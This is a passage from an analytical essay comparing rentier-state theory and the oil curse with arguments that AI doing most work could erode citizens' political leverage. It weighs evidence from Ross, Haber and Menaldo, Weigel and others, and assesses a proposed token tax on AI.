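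Most of this income is economic rent, meaning income beyond what a producer needs to keep producing. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. Every economy contains some rent, but Beblawi calls a country a rentier state when rent dominates its economy, comes largely from abroad, takes only a few people to generate and goes mainly to the government. The foreign origin is crucial to his definition because a country that lives on domestic rent still needs a productive economy to pay it. Foreign buyers of oil can support a country that produces little else.

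### Low taxes, favours and force

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that oil revenue let a government grow without taxing its citizens, which made it independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

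In early modern Europe, a king who wanted money for a war needed merchants to declare their goods and landowners to pay taxes, and they could demand a say in return. The argument about taxes is that oil income removes the need for this bargain. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the traditional merchant class after the discovery of oil. The reverse seems to have happened in Jordan, where foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s and pressure for political representation grew. But the political scientist John Waterbury objects that heavy taxes in the Middle East have historically provoked revolts, not demands for democracy.

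Governments can also use rent to buy support. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Ordinary citizens could usually get a government job. When Kuwait's unofficial stock market collapsed in 1982, the government compensated "small investors", a group that included anyone owed up to 2 million dinars, or about $6.75 million.

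Governments also use resource income to pay for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia turned to both public benefits and security. King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending, including housing, higher minimum pay for state employees and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

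If a government starts taxing again, the effect depends on which of these mechanisms had kept citizens quiet. If it was low taxes, new taxes should lead citizens to demand a say. If it was favours or police, the government could raise taxes safely as long as it kept paying for them. But favours and police can fail too. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and a large army, but he lost power in the revolution of 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol linked his weakness to the fact that he did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class.

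The Gulf also shows that being needed doesn't always give people power. Beblawi describes how foreign workers did much of the productive work but had no political rights, while citizens collected a share of the rent. A Kuwaiti could earn money by lending his name to a foreigner's business, since the law reserved most trades for citizens. As oil wealth grew in the 1970s, governments tightened the restrictions on foreigners. The Gulf economies needed foreign workers as a group, but an employer could replace any one of them and the state could deport those who complained.

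### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, past democracy scores and whether a country belonged to the group of rich industrial countries. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the estimated loss was about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and yields the state little rent.

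The estimated harm was greatest in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion worth a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

He also checked how oil might have this effect. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, its estimated effect should shrink once the comparison is between countries that tax to a similar extent. He repeated this for spending and the military:

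| Added to the comparison | Its own link with democracy | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits | More democratic | 17% smaller |
| Government consumption as a share of GDP | Less democratic | 7% smaller |
| Military spending as a share of national income | Less democratic, but weakly | 6% smaller |
| Military personnel as a share of the workforce | Less democratic | 7% larger |

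Taxes appear to be the most important of these channels, but account for only about a sixth of oil's effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He inferred that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

The more serious weakness, reported in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross compared each country only with its own past. This method, known as fixed effects, accounts for lasting differences between countries. Researchers use it because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and no list of controls covers them all.

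Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on that objection in 2011, using data going back to 1800. They followed countries over time and found no sign that oil income made countries less democratic. In their main model, it was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In only eight did democracy tend to fall as resource income rose. In 19 the two tended to rise together, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

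Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. Until 1918 no country produced $100 worth per person a year at 2007 prices, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept much of the rent until the governments of oil-producing countries took over their assets, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, these takeovers raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If the theory is about governments with large rents, the relevant period starts in about the 1970s.

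Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also criticise the study of the 53 countries for having no comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so a study that looks only at oil states could wrongly credit oil with the improvement.

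Andersen and Ross's finding holds under the fixed-effects test that the 2001 result failed, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score by 1 point over five years if they date the change in oil's effect to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They concede that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and reanalysed the dispute, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

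Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, argues that investment in extraction favours democracies over dictatorships, so comparing countries understates any harm oil does to democracy. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries, because investors fear instability and expropriation. He also cites a review of 29 studies that found a negative effect of oil on democracy overall. In his own data, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960.

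Smith and Waldner think any such curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia. They also point out that the small Gulf emirates might not have survived as independent countries without oil, so the data contain few similar emirates without oil to compare them with. When they correct for this selection problem, they find no curse. Even in Ross's original study, oil's estimated effect fell by about 60 per cent once he allowed for other ways in which the Arabian Peninsula was different.

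There is fairly good evidence that since about 1980 oil has helped existing autocracies survive, especially in the Gulf. The evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that the effect depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are. This limits how well oil states can predict what AI revenue would do to a democracy.

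### Asking people to pay

Countries that tax heavily also differ from others in other ways, so comparing countries can't show whether taxes themselves make people more demanding. An experiment can test this by choosing at random whom to tax. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) describes the best-known such experiment, in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door to register properties and ask for a property tax, and a lottery decided which of 356 neighbourhoods they visited. For most residents, it was the first time the state had asked them for a formal tax.

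Only 0.1 per cent of owners paid the tax in the neighbourhoods without a campaign, compared with 11.6 per cent where collectors visited. Weigel then measured whether residents went to town hall meetings or handed in an evaluation of the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies that roughly 21 per cent of residents took part there, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. For the average person, taking part required time and travel worth about a day's household income.

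Paying the tax can hardly explain the whole increase. If the campaign had affected only people who paid, it would have had to cause more than four in ten of them to take part. It seems more likely that the collectors' visit also affected people who never paid. Weigel found that residents of taxed neighbourhoods came to see the government as more capable, which may have made them think it was worth talking to.

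For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler randomly divided 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, and used an awareness campaign to make some of them think of the district's budget as tax money and others as a windfall. People in the tax group were more inclined to monitor the budget and to act against a politician who misused it. Information about how the district spent its money also made people in the windfall group care more. The campaign changed what people knew about public money without changing what they paid, so it is weaker evidence about taxation than the Congolese experiment. Still, it suggests that openness about spending can partly replace taxation in getting citizens to hold a government to account.

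Both experiments support the claim that taxation makes people demand more of their government, but neither tested whether the government gave them more. A provincial government that needs reluctant taxpayers to cooperate has some reason to respond, while a wealthy monarchy with a strong police force has much less.

### Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Norway and Alaska

Fuel exports were worth 19 per cent of Venezuela's GDP in 1995 and 13 per cent of Norway's, according to Ross. That difference is too small to explain why Venezuela became a dictatorship and Norway remained one of the world's most stable democracies. Conditions in each country before oil are a better guide to the outcome, though an imperfect one.

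| | Institutions when the oil was found | Fuel exports, 1995 | What households pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy, six years old | 34% of GDP | 15% VAT, no income tax on wages |
| Venezuela | Military dictatorship | 19% of GDP | VAT and income tax |
| Norway | Parliamentary democracy | 13% of GDP | 25% VAT and substantial income tax |
| Alaska | American state, nine years old | – | Federal taxes, no state income or sales tax |

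Saudi Arabia is a recent test of the theory about taxes. Oil's share of government revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 2013 to about 60 per cent in 2024, partly because the government introduced a 5 per cent VAT in 2018 and raised it to 15 per cent in 2020. The country still has no elected national assembly. This fits both Ross's finding that people respond to a new tax soon or not at all and the view that spending and policing matter more than low taxes. But most government revenue still comes from oil, so the king has not yet had to depend on taxpayers.

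Venezuela shows that institutions can improve or deteriorate after oil arrives. Its oil industry grew under a dictator in the 1920s, but the country had elected governments from 1958. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil kept this democracy stable because parties could share revenue instead of fighting over taxes. The arrangement weakened when oil income fell in the 1980s and 1990s. After Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, his government spent large sums from the state oil company outside the normal budget, and elections gradually became less fair. Venezuela also had a fund to save oil revenue for bad years, but governments changed its rules and had spent most of the money by 2003.

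Norway, by contrast, already had an elected parliament, independent courts and a competent tax administration when Phillips Petroleum found a large oilfield in the North Sea in 1969. Oil companies pay 78 per cent tax on their profits, and the state also owns large stakes in the fields. Since 1996 the government has put its net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, to avoid pushing up Norwegian prices and wages. The fund passed 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) in 2025.

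A spending rule limits what governments take out. On average, they may spend only the return they expect after inflation, which they now put at 3 per cent a year. From a fund of 20 trillion kroner, that would allow

0.03 × 20 trillion = 600 billion kroner a year

or about 107,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. This money covers about a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most of what remains. Norway therefore has a huge resource income without being a state that can do without taxpayers. The rule is a political commitment that any parliamentary majority could abandon, so it lasts only as long as voters and parties support it.

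Alaska pays part of its oil wealth directly to residents. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which now holds more than $100,000 per resident. Politicians can spend only the fund's earnings, not its principal. Since 1982 the state has used those earnings to pay almost every resident, children included, an equal annual dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

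Alaskans defend their dividend fiercely, even though they pay no state income tax and receive a cheque, which according to the theory about taxes should make them politically passive. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for public services, and 83 per cent said no. An equal, visible payment gives everyone a reason to watch what politicians do with the fund, although it may also encourage people to protect their cheque at the expense of schools and roads. However, Alaska is a US state rather than an independent country, so its residents pay federal taxes, federal courts protect their right to vote, and they can move to another state.

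Existing institutions probably helped Norway and Alaska because legislators and voters could already check the government when oil arrived. A Norwegian prime minister who wanted to spend the fund on favours would need votes in parliament, and an Alaskan governor faces a legislature and regular elections. In Saudi Arabia, the monarchy received the oil income before any such checks were securely established. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth, since Norway was already rich in 1969 and Ross's estimates suggest that oil does less harm in rich countries.

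### Being poor and being powerless

Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. In the Saudi statistics authority's 2018 household survey, the average income of a Saudi household was 14,823 riyals a month, or about $3,950. For a household of six, that is about $22 per person a day, compared with the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3. An average can hide much hardship, and Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, saw very poor conditions in the south-west of the country in 2017. But an average this high is not compatible with any plausible claim that most Saudis are destitute.

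The statement was much closer to the truth about Venezuela a few years ago. The World Bank has not classified the country since 2021, for lack of reliable data. A survey by the Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas found that about 77 per cent of people had incomes below the extreme poverty line in 2021, although later rounds found much lower figures. This poverty followed a collapse in oil revenue, as prices fell after 2014, the state oil company decayed and the United States imposed sanctions. Production dropped from about 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s to around half a million in 2020. Venezuela is a poor example of a government that grew rich and stopped looking after its people, because by then it had lost most of its oil income.

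The mistake matters because it confuses poverty with powerlessness. A well-paid engineer in Riyadh can't help vote out a government, though a poor farmer in India can. Rentier-state theory predicts the engineer's situation, since a government with plenty of rent has good reason to keep its citizens comfortable. But they have little protection if it stops doing so.

Saudi Arabia and Alaska have both cut what they pay their people. In May 2020, after oil prices crashed, the Saudi finance ministry announced that it would triple VAT and stop a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals for state employees. Citizens had no vote on either decision and could not vote out the government that made them. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut that year's oil-fund dividend to residents roughly in half. Two years later Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore it in full. The legislature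 refused to pay that much, but voters could remove its members too.

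## The argument that governments will stop needing their citizens

The ruler of an oil state can manage without most citizens' taxes but still needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. AI that can do essentially all work could do those jobs too. Two works from early 2025 argue that ordinary people would then lose their influence over governments as well as their wages, even in today's democracies.

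### From lost work to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Irwin and colleagues took their third risk from this paper. Its argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part in them.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including artist, adviser and companion.
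3. Firms and governments that keep people in those roles will lose out to competitors that don't.
4. As fewer people take part, economies, cultures and governments come under less pressure to serve them.
5. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist.

In the fifth step, a company could replace its staff and spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. Former employees who want the government to protect jobs would then face a richer opponent and a less sympathetic public. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose influence in this way, and might even die out if the economy stopped leaving them the resources they need to live.

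How far governments serve people out of need is debatable. If habit, belief and law matter as much, people who lost their economic role would have less influence but would still have some. The third step is also doubtful for the most powerful people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They could agree on limits, and honest AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. It estimates that if AI does what its owners want, a small group taking nearly all power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it. But most citizens would also be disempowered if a small group took power.

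Drago and Laine's main concern in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is that ordinary people will lose power to states and companies. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a software company offers free meals because a good engineer could leave. Once AI does the work, neither expense brings a return. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for them.

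The name comes from the resource curse, but Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to train its people for other industries because its oil will eventually run out or lose its value, while a state that got its revenue from AI would have no such reason.

Drago and Laine's argument about returns covers only one of the two reasons governments have to invest in their citizens. A government that gains nothing from educating children can still lose an election if it closes their schools. Drago and Laine reply that people without money struggle to make demands, and that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind other states. They accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but doubt that many countries could do the same.

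*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI companies could gain the power that workers lose. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In this scenario, governments trying to stay ahead of China exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data rules, and help fund and guard them. Other firms dismiss their staff and come to rely on a few AI suppliers, which can then raise prices or cut off a customer. An AI company could halt a whole country's firms by withdrawing its service, as workers can with a general strike. It could also bargain over public spending, because the government would depend on the taxes it pays.

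This part of the scenario requires a few companies to control AI. Carvalho thought this had become less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing power has so far concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators.

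Carvalho's second mechanism could work even if AI were cheap. A family that owns a car factory pays wages, sells cars and buys food, and the government collects tax at each step. If the family refitted the factory to build robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no wages or sales to tax. The rich would also have less contact with everyone else and might care less about them. The government could still tax the factory and the land, because a property tax doesn't require a sale, but whether it would do so depends on who controls it.

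### Five sources of leverage

Citizens can put pressure on governments in several ways, and AI would weaken some much more directly than others.

| Source of leverage | What AGI would change | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| Work and strikes | Machines keep producing during a strike | Almost certain, if machines can do all the work and owners can afford enough of them |
| Taxes on work | Revenue comes from AI companies and their owners instead | Likely, but governments choose what to tax |
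| Military service | Drones and robots replace soldiers | Likely eventually, though armies still need many people |
| The cost of putting down a revolt | Surveillance finds organisers, and machines replace reluctant police | Plausible, with some evidence from China |
| Votes and law | Nothing directly | Disputed |

Automation could make strikes more powerful before it makes them ineffective. Suppose a port loses £2 million a day when its 1,000 dockers strike, and machines then take over nine-tenths of the work. If the machines can run alone, a strike by the remaining 100 dockers costs the port £200,000 a day. But if the machines can't run without them, a strike still costs £2 million a day, and each striker has ten times as much leverage as before. Wages follow a similar path in Korinek and Suh's model, where automation raises pay until too little human work is left.

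European governments are a long way from being able to do without taxes on work. In the figures that Bastani and colleagues use for the EU, labour receives about 52 per cent of value added. At the average tax rates of 37 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income, labour provides about two-thirds of what the two taxes raise. It would still provide 63 per cent after the paper's benchmark step in automation. The two taxes raise equal amounts when

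0.37 × labour share = 0.196 × (1 − labour share)

which happens at a labour share of about 35 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest watching corporate taxes, which provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. They would take a rise towards the levels of oil states as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

Revolts often succeed because security forces refuse to shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An armed drone would fire on such a crowd if its software allowed it, although a legislature could require software that prevents this. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier, because a coup would need fewer people's cooperation but programmers could also build in stricter controls.

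Surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped reduce later unrest. China also exports such technology, often to autocracies and weak democracies. This evidence is about existing technology, so the claim doesn't depend on AGI.

### Did elites share power because they had to?

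The theory that elites gave poor people the vote to avoid revolution is an important part of the historical case. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson published the best-known version in 2000. Suppose a poor household earns 20 a year. A revolution would leave it with 30 a year if it succeeded and 10 if it failed. With an 80 per cent chance of success, revolting is worth

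0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26

and the elite has to offer the household at least 6 more a year to prevent it.

But the threat of revolt is temporary. If people can organise one in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a slump, the elite has no reason to keep paying in the other nine. To average 6 a year by paying only in the dangerous year, it would have to pay 60, three times the household's normal income. Poor people have no reason to believe a promise of future payments. The elite therefore gives them the vote, so that they can secure the money themselves after the danger has passed.

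If surveillance and drones cut the chance of success to 50 per cent, revolting is worth only 20, and the elite doesn't have to offer anything. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses the same logic in a model of how capitalism survives crises. In that model, the elite gives up exactly enough to prevent a revolution, so the threat affects policy even though nobody revolts. Political rights and the welfare state make the elite's promises binding. The model predicts regime change in a severe enough crisis, but not whether the new regime would be more or less democratic.

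The theory also gives a reason to think that voting would still protect people after AI. The vote is useful to poor people because it keeps working after the threat of revolt has gone. If it stopped working as soon as elites felt safe, it would be no better than a promise. But in a later model, Acemoglu and Robinson allowed elites to overthrow a democracy when redistribution cost them too much.

There is good evidence that fear of revolution helped to spread the vote. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was high. The theory can also explain why Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions in Germany in the 1880s while banning socialist organisations. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a strong workers'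 movement made the threat of revolution there more or less permanent. The elite therefore had to keep paying for these benefits, so workers could believe its promises without a transfer of power.

Other extensions of the vote fit less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although there was no danger of them overthrowing the government. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate for its own reasons. With few voters, politicians won elections by handing out favours, while a larger electorate made them compete by offering sewers and clean water, which the rich also needed. On this account, elites can gain from democracy even if they don't fear the poor. But part of the gain may have come from having healthy workers, which would matter less to an elite with robots.

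### What mass armies changed

Military service is a separate explanation for equality. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which scarce bronze favoured a small elite in chariots, while cheaper iron let rulers arm many ordinary men. Power became less centralised and inequality fell. But the pattern has large exceptions. Assyria and imperial Rome had big armies with iron weapons and gave most of their people no say in government.

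Evidence from the twentieth century is stronger, at least on taxes. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared top tax rates across rich countries. America's top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and Britain's from about 8 per cent before the First World War to 60 per cent in 1920. Countries that stayed out of the war raised theirs much less. Extending the vote had little effect on top rates by itself, which counts against the expectation that voters without jobs will tax the owners of AI heavily.

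Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increase to beliefs about fairness. When governments forced young men to fight while others grew rich from the war, many people thought the rich should pay more. Unlike bargaining power, this argument works by persuading people that a tax is just. Drone armies would remove this argument for taxing the rich, but AI could provide a new one, for instance that companies trained their models on the writing of millions of people they never paid.

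The link between fighting and voting is weaker. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights, and Britain's reform of 1918 fits that pattern. But that reform excluded women under 30, many of whom had worked in munitions factories. Imperial Russia introduced conscription for all classes in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Armies also still need people. Ukraine lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, even though both sides in the war were using drones on a huge scale.

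Japan's samurai show what can happen to a group that a state no longer needs. Carvalho describes them as skilled swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. In the early 1870s, roughly a third of government spending still went to their hereditary stipends. The government introduced conscription in 1873 and replaced the stipends with bonds worth much less in 1876. Samurai in the south-west rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. This closely parallels a government cutting a basic income once its recipients have lost their leverage. But the samurai were a privileged minority without a vote, and the cut freed money for a state that had many other people to satisfy.

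### Pensioners do little work and have plenty of power

Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that governments look after only those who produce. Most don't work, strike or fight, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho himself writes that the welfare state "cannot be dismantled" at present, and asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security.

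The US federal government spends several times as much on each old person as on each child, although children will be paying taxes for decades. State and local spending on schools narrows the gap, but a government that invested in people mainly for future revenue would be unlikely to favour the old. Pensioners' votes are probably a large part of the reason for this spending. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25.

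Workers also support pensions because they expect to retire, and because many would otherwise have to support their parents. Most people think pensioners have earned their money by working and paying tax. Other people outside work get less protection. The British government froze most working-age benefits in cash terms from 2016 to 2020, while the triple lock kept raising the state pension. If AI kept people from ever having a job, they could not claim to have earned their income in the same way.

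On the other hand, people without jobs would have far more votes than pensioners do. About a fifth of British people are over 65, and governments already fear losing their votes. If AI did nearly all the work, people without jobs would be almost the entire electorate, and no party could win without them. The pensioner example is strong evidence that people can do well without being productive, as long as elections still decide who governs.

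Drago and Laine reply more broadly that governments came to care about their citizens when freedom and education also made states stronger. Bismarck's Germany needed workers and soldiers, and so did every country that later built a welfare state. There has therefore never been a democracy in which almost nobody's work was needed, and pensioners have always lived among people whose work was needed. This makes the example of pensions less reassuring, but it doesn't show that welfare states would collapse, because institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them.

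### Would votes still count?

The legal right to vote doesn't depend on a person's productivity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities through which AI systems could own property, and considers the objection that AI systems would end up controlling much of the economy. It answers that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute the gains to those who lost their jobs. India partly supports this answer. It has held competitive elections for most of the period since 1951, although the great majority of its voters have never paid income tax. But those voters still worked, on farms and elsewhere, and paid taxes on what they bought.

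A legal right to vote can become worthless if nobody enforces it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and only 1,342 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests with exemptions for most white men. The Fifteenth Amendment still banned racial discrimination in voting, but the federal government did not enforce it. Louisiana's landowners needed Black workers throughout this period. The case supports the worry that people need some other power to keep their vote, but it also shows that being needed as workers is not enough to protect it.

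Elections could also continue without having much effect. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) warns that concentrated wealth and power could preserve only the façade of democracy. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, similarly said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that laws, elections and strikes could all survive on paper while a small group made the important decisions. A government might, for example, be unable to regulate an AI company that also ran the country's tax system and air defences.

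Voters also need to understand what their government is doing. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models how specialised work affects this understanding, and finds that automation can raise or lower it. Suppose six clerks each score 2 out of 10 for understanding how the whole system works, and four coordinators each score 7, for an average of 4. If AI replaces three clerks, the average among those still working rises to 4.9, but if it replaces two coordinators, it falls to 3.25. The average covers only people in work, so it could rise while the displaced clerks understood no more than before. AGI would leave almost nobody with a job to learn from, although people might learn more about politics from honest AI advisers than they ever did from their jobs.

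### Owning the machines

If people own the AI systems, they receive the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even without wages people would keep their capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those at more than 50 per cent. This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose economic power. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that ordinary citizens would lose it, because the poorer half of American households own only about 2 to 3 per cent of the country's household wealth, and the same notes expect ownership to become very concentrated.

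David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership is safe even for the rich. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison is fair for relative power, because land rents shrank as a share of British income while profits grew. But most aristocrats stayed comfortable, and some grew richer from coal or from land in growing towns. A citizen with a broad portfolio of shares would also own part of the new industry, unlike a landowner who had only farms.

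Ownership also relies on the state. Retired people can live on their savings because courts and police protect them from stronger people. Courts and police could also protect people from much more capable machines, but only if whoever controlled those institutions wanted them to. The samurai, for example, had valuable hereditary rights to stipends until the government changed the rules.

### Time to react

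*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence is less urgent than a sudden coup, since people will understand the problem better once it begins and could use AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that by then the companies that profit from automation may have gained enough influence over politics and public opinion to block a response.

Two other works suggest that public resistance could slow AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' paper, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Building AI takes years of investment, and data centres need planning permission and electricity. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* expects voters to be furious if an economic boom leaves them out, and thinks they may prevent it.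 It also doubts that AI companies can avoid this backlash by designing a new social contract in advance, because people usually win such contracts by demanding them.

This gives citizens a strong bargaining position for a while. A town council can refuse permission for a data centre, and the electricians who wire it can strike. A government that wants the tax revenue from AI would have to offer both of them something. How long they could keep bargaining would depend partly on robots. A company whose machines could build and power its data centres would no longer need the electricians, though it would still need the council's permission.

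## The token tax and other replacements for taxes on work

Citizens who can still block a data centre or win an election could use that power to demand a tax on AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass one before they lose their incentive to look after people who no longer work. Their token tax would add a percentage to the bill for using a model. AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $100 for tokens would owe the government $10. AI companies with revenue below a certain level would be exempt.

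The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model. If someone in Athens paid an American company for a chatbot, Greece would collect the tax even if the data centre was in Virginia. This would help most countries, since few have a leading AI company whose profits they can tax. VAT in the European Union already works this way for private customers, who pay their own country's rate on digital services. A token tax there would amount to a higher rate of VAT on AI.

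American companies would pay much of a token tax, and the American government has fought similar taxes. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than a single country could, as the EU did when it passed its data-protection law and its AI Act.

### Counting tokens

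Many AI companies run their models on computers that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies check the tax in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the number of tokens that the AI company reports with its own records.
2. If it can't verify the number, it applies a norm, which is the average number of tokens that this type of model uses.
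3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now auditors would need the inside access of the third stage, which companies resist to protect their trade secrets. A model may write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a short answer, and a company could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports. Google also runs its own models in its data centres, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, but that wouldn't provide an independent check.

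The amount of text in a token also varies. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and one tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into three tokens while another keeps it as one. The differences between languages are much larger. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A fixed tax of one cent per 1,000 tokens could therefore charge one cent for a document in English and 15 cents for its translation. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different models and languages.

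Most of this trouble disappears if the tax is a percentage of the bill, as in their example. The tax office would then need to know what customers paid, as it does for a restaurant, but not how many tokens they used. However, a percentage tax loses an advantage that Irwin and colleagues claim for a token tax over a tax on computing operations. They point out that if a company finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, it pays half as much computing tax but the same token tax. This holds if the token tax is a fixed amount per token. If it is a percentage and competition halves the price too, the tax also falls by half, and a free chatbot produces no bill to tax.

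A firm can avoid the token tax by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and running it on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, which would be a large system to build just to enforce a sales tax.

### A firm that replaces its staff pays nothing

The token tax is meant to make up for lost wages, but it would exempt business use, so an employer that replaced its staff with AI would not pay it. If a hotel replaces a booking clerk who costs €40,000 a year with an AI service that costs €4,000, the government loses €14,800 at the EU's average tax rate on labour of 37 per cent. Even without the exemption, a 10 per cent token tax would recover only €400 of that, and less as AI gets cheaper. Recovering the full amount would take a rate of 370 per cent.

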